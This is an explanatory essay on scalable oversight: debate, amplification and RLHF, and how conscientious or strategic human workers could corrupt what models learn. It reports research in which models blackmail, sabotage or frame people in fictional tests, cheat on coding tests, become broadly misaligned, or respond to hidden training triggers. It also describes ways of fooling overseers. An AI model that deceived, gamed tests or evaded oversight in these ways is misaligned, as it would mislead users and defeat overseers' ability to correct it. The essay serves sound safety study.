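Designers might try to remove the judge's reason to deviate, for example by using human-judged debates only for training and discarding the debaters' answers. Users would see answers only from debates judged by an AI system that predicts what a human would have decided. The human judge then knows nobody will act on the answer they choose. But the verdict still trains the systems, so Bob can still win by arguing that the world needs more replies like this one. Collman concludes that discarding the answers changes the problem only slightly.

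Designers could also choose a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences. Collman imagines recruiting "Kant 2.0", after Immanuel Kant, the philosopher who held that some duties bind us regardless of results. Very able debaters might talk even this judge out of their principles. If they couldn't, Collman doubts that we would want an AI system based on the judge's values. A rigid judge might reward a correct answer that was dangerous to publish. A second judge who cared about consequences could filter out such answers, but Collman doesn't think we can find any human who would stick to the rules in all circumstances. Still, better judges might delay the problem considerably.

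Collman is more positive about restricting the answers. If the debaters can say only "yes" or "no", or must choose from a list, Bob cannot propose a plan for saving the world. A judge could still pick the wrong option on purpose because of its consequences, as the judge who disliked the harder appeal form did. Collman thinks the restriction would in practice remove the problem he describes, but that it would also have drawbacks. Many questions have no fixed list of answers, and someone who has to ask a series of yes-or-no questions may switch to a less safe system that answers directly. Sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding, and that answer may not be on the list. He still thinks the restriction may be a good idea if nothing else is safe.

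A third AI system could be added to each debate as an advocate for the rules, trained to persuade the judge to follow the instructions. But training it probably requires human judgement, which brings back the original difficulty. There is also an argument that perfect debaters would make the advocate useless. If a persuasive case for following the rules existed, the debaters would foresee that it would work and answer the question directly. They would ignore the question only when no such case would succeed. With imperfect debaters, the advocate might do some good. If its appeals worked 30% of the time, debaters would still gamble on ignoring the question, and the advocate would sometimes win the judge over.

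The remaining option is to replace the human judge altogether, so that an AI system judges every debate instead of only most of them. The AI judge would need to serve our values within certain limits, without applying them afresh to every verdict. Collman doesn't know how to build one, though he thinks someone might find an approach he would trust. He is also less sure that his argument carries over to amplification, because the thing in the box may be a corrigible assistant whose motives differ from a human's.

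He expects the format to matter too, and thinks judges who see only one step of a debate would be harder to draw away from the question. Adding supervisors seems less promising to him, because a debater who previously had to persuade the judge would now just have to persuade the supervisors as well.

### Workers with colleagues and supervisors

In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Christiano responded to the version of this worry that concerns HCH and amplification. Collman had asked him how serious a problem the human's motives were. In Collman's view, any human would ignore the assigned question given a large enough incentive, especially the rational, altruistic people whom designers would most like to amplify. As the system became more capable, a worker could do more and more good by ignoring the question, and would eventually do so. The worker might even deceive people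 for those people's own good, and overseers would then have to distinguish benevolent from malicious deception.

Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he and Collman disagreed. He pictured the "human" in these schemes as a process that real people carry out, similar to the way AI developers already use outside contractors to produce training data, rather than as an altruist working alone. The contractors would talk to each other and to the people who designed the work about the procedure, the values it might reflect, and the cases on which they disagree.

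The designers would also collect human answers to the kinds of questions that matter, instead of guessing what people would do in untested situations. If a model began to produce outputs that tempted or threatened the contractors, whom the designers know and work with, Christiano would count that as a bad outcome in itself, partly because it would make the job stressful. The designers would flag any model that kept producing such outputs, coach the contractors, and talk through the tricky cases with them.

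He also thought Collman had exaggerated how much depends on the individual. Workers make few value judgements, because most of these come from the procedure they help to run. They don't need to be especially wise or creative. Some will do sloppy work if nobody can monitor them, and some of their errors will be systematic, perhaps even worse than random. But designers can look for such errors, and most wouldn't lead the combined system to pursue large-scale aims of its own.

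This is a good reply to the premise that a worker who sees a chance to do more good will set the instructions aside. A supervisor would soon talk to a contractor who repeatedly and openly voted for non-answers. The designers could also leave those votes out of the training data, so that they no longer influenced future answers as the contractor intended. The worker with the appeal-form question would benefit too, since they could ask a colleague what the list was for.

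For ordinary work, the reply also refutes the premise that a great deal is always at stake. In debate, Bob gives the judge a plan for saving the world. A worker in amplification who has to count last year's appeals has no such plan unless a helper supplies one, and early in training the helpers can't. So counting the appeals is probably the most useful thing this worker can do with the next ten minutes.

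The reply is much weaker against the premise that the most valuable output rarely depends on the question. A direct answer will be worth more if designers choose questions that matter, but when the system knows more than they do about what to ask, a different output may still be better.

It also leaves open the case of very capable systems, as Christiano more or less acknowledges. He says the salient issue is whether outputs optimised strongly enough by machine learning could lead the human to behave malignly. He treats this as separate from the question of motives, because any human would find such outputs difficult to handle. But Bob's reply to "What is 2 + 2?" is an output of this kind, and it works by appealing to the judge's good motives. If supervisors and colleagues share those motives, they might discuss the difficult case and all agree that Bob should win.

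Collman conceded to Christiano that he had been thinking too much about an isolated human. He still felt there was a significant issue, though he found it hard to state. He worried more about persuasion than about threats or bribes. The content of a question might reveal that the person asking it had great resources, and so put the worker in a situation unlike any in the training data. He also argued that a worker who can write anything makes a value judgement with every reply, whether or not anyone asked for one, because they have chosen that reply over others.

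Collman then described a worker who wants to use the system for some greater good but gives direct answers to stay on the project. He thought it unsafe for a model to learn from such a worker, who is hiding their aims from the designers. He added that his worry might still turn out to be unfounded on closer scrutiny, and the thread ends there.

This worker would pass most of the checks that Christiano describes, since all their answers so far are faithful. Coaching might produce more workers like this if it teaches contractors which replies get them into trouble without changing what they want. How much that matters depends on whether a model trained on their answers could learn anything about the motives behind them.

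## What does a trained model learn from a worker who deviates?

Suppose the worker with the appeal-form question covertly sends back wordings that will help claimants. If the city only wants one report, it gets one misleading report. In iterated amplification, the reply may also become a training example of how to answer such questions.

If two of the 20,000 transcripts that workers write contain a question like this one, then at the same rate, a finished model that answers ten million questions for other cities will get about 1,000 similar ones. No worker will see any of these. A colleague in the tree could have noticed an odd reply and asked someone else, but distillation discards the tree and keeps the answers. The helpers in the next round of training may then repeat the deviation, and people will build further answers on the helpers' replies.

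The model may not repeat the worker's reply exactly, either. It could learn the false belief that worked examples on forms put people off, or it could learn to mislead clients whenever that would protect somebody. Both lessons fit the reply, so designers could tell them apart only by looking at how the model answers questions the worker never answered.

### Aligned because it imitates a person

Designers who want a model that always stays on task don't want it to imitate a decent person in cases like the "42" one, even though that imitation was supposed to make it safe. Critics have not seen a good argument that the model would still be aligned in those cases. Even if designers removed every transcript in which a worker left the task, the remaining examples would come from people with the same motives.

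Designers could also give the workers a rulebook and hope that a model trained on rule-following learns to follow rules. But the model may later face a question that gives it a stronger reason to break the rules than any question in training did. The training examples don't show what to do then, so some models would keep following the rulebook and others wouldn't. It isn't clear which the designers should prefer, since for any fixed set of rules there are surely situations in which a person ought to break them. At least one defender of amplification came to think that the scheme assumes designers already have very powerful tools for inspecting what a model has learned, and this worried them.

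### When one labeller exaggerates

Even people who stick to the task may want to influence the model, and training gives them a way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, labellers compare pairs of outputs, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport their preferences whenever this moves the finished model closer to what they want. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

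One of their examples has two labellers and two possible actions. Applied to housing, the first labeller cares only about claimants' access to benefits and the second only about savings. Policy A scores ½ on access and ½ on savings, while policy B scores ¾ on access and 0 on savings.

| | Total score of A | Total score of B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labellers are honest | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | A |
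| The first pretends to dislike savings | (½ − ½) + ½ = ½ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | B |

By pretending to hate savings, the first labeller gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second gets nothing. A conscientious person might well do this for the claimants' sake.

The damage can be much worse than in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

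With *k* labellers, a strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, may achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or 20% for five labellers. This is because voting theory shows that such a method must in effect either obey one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options, and either can do badly.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an outcome and takes the median of these values, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five labellers value savings at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the first one reports −1 instead of 0.2, the average falls from 0.4 to 0.16, but the median stays at 0.4. Under some further assumptions, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n*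 is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound on the group's loss grows with √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *k* is the number of labellers, so recruiting more labellers helps only if each of them also makes many more comparisons.

These are worst-case theorems about people whose preferences are a weighted sum of known features, so we can't use them to estimate how much harm a real labeller would do. They also count an honest dislike of the harder form as legitimate data, because the labels are supposed to record what people want. But the same dislike would lead a worker in amplification to deviate if they had to supply a list of wordings. The median isn't an obvious improvement for such a worker, because it limits the influence of one person who is right about the harm as much as that of one who exaggerates.

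### Could a model pick up a hidden motive?

A labeller's exaggeration shows up in the data, but the worker Collman described to Christiano might leave no trace. That worker would like to use the system for some greater good but answers every question directly to stay on the project. Collman worried that designers want to show a model how to answer questions but actually show it the output of people trying to demonstrate this. A model might infer something about those people from the pattern of their errors.

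If the worker's replies are exactly the ones a faithful worker would have given, the two sets of training data are identical and carry the same risk. The worker's own motive can make a difference only if it affects some of the replies, perhaps by slightly slanting an answer about claimants. These rare slips must also affect what the model learns, instead of being lost as noise. The model must then come to produce them through something like a general aim, rather than by memorising each one as an exception, and that aim must carry over to new questions where it matters.

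A few slanted answers could be strong evidence of a hidden aim. Suppose faithful workers slant 1 in 1,000 answers about claimants by accident, and workers with a hidden aim slant 1 in 100. If a worker slants 5 answers out of 500, the evidence favours the hidden aim by (0.01/0.001)⁵ × (0.99/0.999)⁴⁹⁵, or about 1,100 to 1. Training a neural network isn't ideal statistical inference, so whether it would use this evidence has to be tested.

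In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose one of five ships for a trading run in a fictional world. One model first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the right ship under the charter was also the most profitable. When the researchers tested them on cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. The models came away from the same examples with opposite motives because their earlier training differed.

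The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the rival motive. The retrained charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the retrained profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. But in ordinary conversation, the retrained charter model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as the original did. Designers who interviewed the two charter models would have learned very little about how differently they chose ships.

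So rare examples can have a strong effect in training, at least in this setting. Collman's worker is a harder case because a careful person's slips would be fewer and more ambiguous than the 164 examples, which showed the rival choice clearly and always in the same direction. The charter and profit motives also came from documents written to instil them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can infer a motive that a demonstrator is trying to hide.

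A model can also learn a bad rule from examples that contain no slips. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution, and the reply praised the user, confirmed the solution, and worked through it. Afterwards, the model tended to agree with users who were wrong. A worker who always does the task because it pays could supply data that is just as free of slips, and designers would have the same trouble knowing which rule the model had learned.

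### Bad habits that spread

Covert deviation raises a different problem because it puts false replies in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by promoting anti-human views. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Very similar training data without the bad habit didn't have this effect.

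They also got some emergent misalignment from data that was merely odd, in which the assistant answered questions about art, music and literature with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. They suggest that training on such replies moves the model away from its usual helpful character, as if the replies had come from someone with bad intentions.

The covert reply about worked examples resembles insecure code in that the client asks for one thing and receives another without being told. The worker meant well, but the reply doesn't show it. A model trained on many such replies could therefore learn a general habit of misleading clients, although a false answer that helps claimants may look less malicious than code with a security hole.

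The effect probably also depends on which model the designers start with. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment spreads unevenly across test questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training predicted some of this variation. Two teams that train different models on the same worker's replies might therefore see different side effects.

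### Does a stated reason change the lesson?

Training a model on insecure code causes less emergent misalignment if the examples include an educational reason for the code. Tan and colleagues explain this as a case of *inoculation prompting*, which means adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. For instance, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers in all-capitals Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

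The same trick worked on emergent misalignment. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, the broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a placebo of similar length and wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, didn't. They think a suitable instruction makes the bad reply less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

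Wichers and colleagues got similar results when they trained a model on programs that pass a visible test but fail on other inputs. When the training prompt asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. But small changes in wording could weaken the method. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

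Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour before training generally worked better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to bring out the behaviour, possibly because models refuse harmful requests, and that telling a model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" was more successful.

An inoculation prompt is an instruction before the reply that ties the behaviour to a particular request, so the model is less likely to show that behaviour elsewhere. A conscientious worker's reason is part of the reply and may have the opposite effect, by teaching the model a principle to apply elsewhere.

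*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence for the second effect. It tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it instead on replies that were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation reduced the rate to about 3%.

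Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced as large an improvement. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the principles Anthropic had written for Claude. A model trained on advice about the same dilemmas without this rewriting still misbehaved 19% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that the content of a reply matters beyond the action it recommends. It doesn't isolate the effect of the stated reason, because the instructions and the rewriting also changed other things about the replies. These are also a company's tests of its own model. Kutasov and colleagues also had success with documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and report that the benefit survived further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results.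 The effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and documents about aligned AI led to much the same scores in realistic tests. In the trading experiment, documents describing the whole charter raised compliance with two rules that the later examples never demonstrated, but only from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Explaining a principle seems to help a model apply it to new cases, but not reliably.

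### Open refusals and covert rewording

Two hypothetical models are trained on the same 10,000 transcripts, except for 200 that contain questions like the one about the appeal form. In the first model's data, the worker refuses openly and explains that the harder form would keep people from money the city owes them. In the second model's data, the worker supplies wordings that will help claimants but claims they will put people off.

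None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so any prediction is partly a guess. The first model would probably refuse similar requests, perhaps even one that no worker ever saw, such as a request about a tax refund form. It might also refuse a city that wanted the list in order to *avoid* confusing wordings. That refusal would be annoying, but the city would know it had received no answer, and designers could search the training data for refusals and revise them.

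The second model is harder to predict. It might learn only some false facts about forms. If it learned to mislead clients for the benefit of others, the city would get bad advice that looked good, and asking the model whether it ever misleads people might not reveal the problem. Emergent misalignment gives designers some reason to fear an even broader habit. Open refusals therefore look safer to train on, mainly because their mistakes are easier to find.

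Inoculation might help designers who suspected covert replies but didn't know which ones they were. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code, and put a secret trigger in the requests for the insecure code. Adding one instruction to every example largely prevented the trigger from causing broad misalignment, even though the instruction mentioned only "an unusual token" and didn't identify it. Housing designers could similarly add to every example an instruction to mislead the city whenever an honest answer would hurt claimants. But they would have to guess the kind of deviation correctly, since instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well.

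A direct test would need at least four models, because the two in this example differ both in whether the worker is honest and in whether the worker gives a reason. Researchers could train two models on refusals, one with reasons and one without, and two on covert replies, one with the worker's private explanation added to the transcripts and one without. The test questions should include some where an honest answer would hurt nobody. If a model gave false answers to those, it would have learned something the worker never meant to teach.

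## Can redundancy correct for workers who deviate?

Designers would worry less about what a model learns from deviations if they could filter them out before training. The obvious way is to give each question to several workers and keep the majority answer. A large system needs something like this anyway, because failures compound.

Suppose a system combines ten decisions, each of which fails 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result. The combination fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of the time. In iterated amplification, the next model learns to imitate the combination, so each of its decisions now fails about 9.6% of the time. Combining ten of those decisions raises the failure rate to about 63%, and after a third round it is above 99.99%.

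### Three agents and a vote

Christiano proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*, which combines several mostly reliable agents into a more reliable group. For a single decision it works like this:

1. The system draws three agents at random.
2. The agents discuss the problem for a while.
3. Each agent proposes an action.
4. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of.
5. The system picks the proposal with the most votes, at random if there is a tie.

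Suppose each of the three agents acts badly with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that at least two act badly is 3ε² − 2ε³. If ε is 1%, this is about 0.03%, which is rare enough to ignore. The chance that exactly one acts badly is about 2.9%, so the method depends on what happens in that case.

If the two good agents always recognise the bad proposal and vote it down, the group fails only 0.03% of the time, so the failure rate drops from ε to the order of ε². If they can't recognise it at all, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the group is no better than one agent. If they recognise it often enough that it wins only one time in ten, the group fails about 0.3% of the time, which is still better than one agent.

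In the best case, ten decisions by such groups have a combined failure rate of about 0.3%, which is lower than the rate for a single decision at the start. Designers could then alternate between combining decisions and checking them. If each combination contains ten decisions, the failure rate falls from round to round only if 10 × 3ε² is less than ε, so ε has to start below about 3.3%. Discussion also makes the group less capable, because it takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem. Designers therefore need to gain more capability from combining decisions than they lose by checking them. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain.

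Engineers deal with unreliable computers more simply, by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because all the correct runs give the same result. But a question for a worker may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If workers pick among these at random, three workers will usually give three different answers. Unless workers with good answers can recognise each other's answers as good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%.

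Agreement is harder still in a task with many steps. Each worker may have a different plan, and if the group adopts one worker's opening step, it commits to a plan that only that worker fully understands. If that worker then fails, the others can't carry on, so the group has to develop a shared plan that any member could follow.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A malicious expert could talk two well-meaning novices into a bad proposal. Even if the novices reject everything the expert proposes, the expert can cast the deciding vote between their own two proposals and pick whichever has a flaw they can't see.

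### When the question causes the deviation

All of this assumes that an agent is unlikely to fail on any given question. Where failure is likely, voting raises the failure rate. If 90% of workers would deviate on some question, and deviators approve of each other's replies, a group of three will deviate about 97% of the time.

Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a person to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of that person see the same argument, all ten will sabotage the work.

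Conscience can have the same effect without anyone trying to mislead. Copies of a worker share a conscience, so if one question in 10,000 troubles the worker, all three copies object to it and the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Designers who assume that the copies fail independently will expect a rate of 3ε², or 3 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

Using different people helps only to the extent that they disagree. Suppose 30% of workers would refuse to help make the appeal form harder. A majority of a three-person panel would refuse about 22% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel almost never would. If 70% of workers would refuse, those majorities would refuse about 78% of the time and almost always, respectively. A larger panel more reliably reflects what most workers would do, which may be neither what the city wanted nor what is right.

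### Splitting a question until it is harmless

Christiano proposes *security amplification* as a remedy for the clever argument. He defines an attack as any series of messages that causes an agent to stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. He aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members by splitting each question so finely that no member sees enough of it for an attack to work.

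This requires a measure of how complex a question is. Suppose a well-meaning person is asked for a random question, and either makes one up or picks one that arises while answering another random question. Let μ(*Q*) be the probability that they produce *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then −log μ(*Q*). In base 2, a question they would produce one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits.

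The argument rests on the hope that any question too simple to split further is also less complex than the simplest attack on a single person. If so, the group can keep splitting more complex questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the whole group must therefore be more complex than an attack on one member. Designers can then build a group out of such groups, and repeat this until any successful attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

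The pieces ought to be simpler than the larger questions because many questions share them. Someone might ask "When did it happen?" about a possible cause of the Great Depression or a possible consequence of the Spanish flu, so this question is more likely to come up than either of the larger ones. This reasoning works as long as the larger question is hard to guess from a piece. If each question has 16 pieces, a piece must leave out about five bits of information, so that even the best guess has at most a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

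Designers could also test for simple attacks. Ten people who each invent a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and deliberately searching for weak points would find attacks faster than asking random questions. Christiano thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe with a limit of about 27 bits, which allows roughly that many questions, and fairly unsafe with about 100 bits, which allows about 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

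He also admitted to large gaps, and was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one. Splitting costs the system some abilities. A translator who never sees a full sentence will translate it badly, and after enough splitting the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary instead of translating. It is an open question whether workers with such a narrow view could together solve arbitrarily hard problems. Pieces of work that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause harm, as when the system decided to settle every appeal before the council could object.

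Conscience creates a further difficulty, because an objectionable question counts as an attack under this definition if it makes a worker stop cooperating. Such a question can be as short as "Which wording would make this form harder to complete?", which the ten people inventing questions could easily write. If the simplest question that troubles a worker is simpler than some of the questions that nobody can split, the argument fails at the start. Designers might be able to split the question about the form further, for example by asking one worker which of two sentences takes longer to read. That worker probably wouldn't object, but only because they couldn't see what the answer was for.

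### Standard tools for unreliable participants

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different participants. Suppose a coordinator sends a decision to two workers, and one of the three is faulty. One worker hears "use the new form" from the coordinator, but the other claims to have heard "drop it". Either the coordinator sent two different messages or the other worker is lying, and the first worker can't tell which. If there were a fourth participant, and still only one were faulty, the others could reach agreement. In general, without unforgeable signatures, *n* participants can reach agreement despite *f* faulty ones only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. A group of 31 workers can therefore tolerate at most ten faulty ones.

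This guarantee is stronger than the one for three agents and a vote, because it holds even if all ten conspire. But designers have to know an upper limit for *f* in advance, and there is no obvious limit to how many people will object to a question. If 21 of the 31 won't help with the appeal form, the theorem no longer applies. When it does apply, the honest participants will settle on the same message, and it will be the sender's message if the sender was honest, but that message may still be false or cruel.

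Companies that buy small pieces of work online often mix in test questions whose answers they already know. A careless worker who gets a fifth of questions wrong will almost certainly fail at least one of 50 tests. If the tests resemble ordinary work, a worker who objects to one question in 10,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing such a question among the 50. Designers could deliberately write objectionable tests, but a worker might recognise them as tests and answer as instructed. Dismissing everyone who failed would also select for workers with fewer scruples.

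In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate workers' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each worker makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to workers who seem accurate, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing much.

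Weighting each worker's answer by their accuracy can let a minority answer win. Suppose two workers who are right 60% of the time say "no", and one who is right 90% of the time says "yes". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

Dawid and Skene assume that workers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Shared scruples break this assumption. Suppose nine out of ten workers covertly answer "no" whenever they are asked whether a wording would put claimants off, and the tenth answers truthfully. Because the method's estimates depend entirely on who agrees with whom, it will treat "no" as the correct answer, the nine as accurate, and the tenth as unreliable. If only one of the ten had objected, it would have rated the objector as unreliable instead.

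### Debates with a mistaken judge

Research on debate has started to address human error directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out four things a developer would need evidence for before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest: that the debaters have learned to play well, that playing well means being honest, that the assistant stays honest in use, and that a small number of errors could do no serious harm.

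This scheme can tolerate random mistakes by judges, because these should cancel out over training. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, since they repeatedly reward the same wrong answers. So Buhl and colleagues require a limit on the systematic error of the human judges and of any model that simulates them. Developers could measure the humans' errors in trial debates about mathematics, where they can check the answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. It is also unclear how low the error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

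They restrict the assistant to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. That would rule out the city's decision about its appeal form, and probably much else that troubles people's consciences. But a judge who thinks companies are developing AI too fast could object even to a purely technical question, such as how to make a model learn from less data, and that judge's errors would be systematic.

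The sketch relies on a form of debate designed to deal with dishonest debaters, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). A liar can split a false claim into many subclaims so that neither debater can find the false one. For example, both may know that a huge number isn't prime but be unable to find its factors. The liar then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none.

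In the new version, a prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round and can score by showing that Bob's estimate was too high or too low. A human judges the last subclaim. If neither debater can find which range contains the factor, Bob can give each of the *q* ranges a 1/*q* chance, and Alice will gain little by challenging him.

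This works for a true claim only if the argument for it is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. (An earlier definition of stability led to an error in the paper's main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.) If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she will lose, which makes the system less useful but doesn't help a liar.

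Stability keeps small doubts about many subclaims from adding up to a large doubt about the conclusion, even if the subclaims are all wrong together. It does not help against a judge who is certain to give the wrong verdict on one of those subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the human's verdict in the last round as the truth, as in their earlier theory, and leave systematic human error to future work.

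In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He therefore lets Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions with any answers he likes. Bob can't list every possible question in advance, so the system freezes a copy of him, called Cliff, and asks Cliff about each question as it comes up. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set of questions. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

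The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the questions people normally receive troubles them, and that Bob may reject 1 in 1,000. If ε is a fraction of those normal questions, Bob can reject all the troubling ones, and Alice has to win without them. But one reader noted that any single topic is a tiny share of all questions, so if Bob chooses what to reject after hearing the topic, he may be able to reject every answer that bears on it, and Alice could then prove very little.

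We could instead count the questions that trained debaters ask people. Bob then can't reject everything relevant, but the assumption about human error may no longer hold. In a debate about the appeal form, one question in five might trouble the judge.

The same reader asked how to measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by how much error the work can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people deviate.

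In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan to focus on debate as a form of amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. They expect raters to favour long answers and answers that match their own opinions, and to rely on such shortcuts when tired. They want debate theory to describe real people more accurately. They suggest that designers could avoid situations in which people are very biased, or model the bias and infer from a person's verdict what they would have said without it.

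If designers treated conscience as a bias, this correction would erase it. Once they knew that a judge always votes against the harder appeal form, they would learn nothing from that vote and would have to estimate how the judge would have voted without the scruple. That would be reasonable if they wanted only the judge's opinion on what would save money. But designers also rely on people to supply values that nobody has written down, and the scruple may be one of them.

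### Do people on a panel err separately?

Redundancy helps most when workers make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They treated three people as a committee and took their most common answer. Without help, committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so committees could have corrected many of Sonnet's errors.

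AI assistance seems to have removed much of this advantage. When people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, committees were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. In another condition, Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Committees were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2% without help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the drop.

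The condition with subtasks is fairly close to the position of a worker in a decomposed system. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Three people who review the same model's answers may well make the same mistakes. Adding more models doesn't easily solve this, because the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more correlated (0.60) than those of people and a model (0.41). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues likewise warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

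*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Designers who want independent objections might similarly give workers the facts about a task before they learn whether a colleague objected. Reliability amplification makes this harder because its agents talk before they vote.

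### One objector among three

Suppose three workers receive the appeal-form question, and two of them list confusing wordings while the third refuses. The third worker may have misread the question or may hold a grudge against the city. Or the other two may not have noticed that the list could keep people from money they are owed. The votes are the same either way, and the majority wins. The workers' records don't help much, because someone who has always counted appeals correctly may still be a poor judge of what is fair. Designers could let a single objection stop the task, but they would have to justify that rule on other grounds, since they can't tell from the vote whether the objector is right.

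If the workers discuss the task before voting, the one who objects can explain what the form would do, and the other two may change their minds. But a worker with a persuasive and mistaken argument could also win the others over, and the vote may be three to nothing in either case. The designers would have to read the discussion to find out which had happened, and a mistaken argument might persuade them too.

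If all three workers refuse covertly, there may be no discussion to read. Each replies that no wording would make the form harder, and the system passes this up the tree as a unanimous finding. Dawid and Skene's method will rate all three as accurate. If the designers choose training examples by worker agreement, they will probably include this one, whereas a split vote might have led someone to recheck the question.

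## Can a worker who sees one fragment recognise a harmful task?

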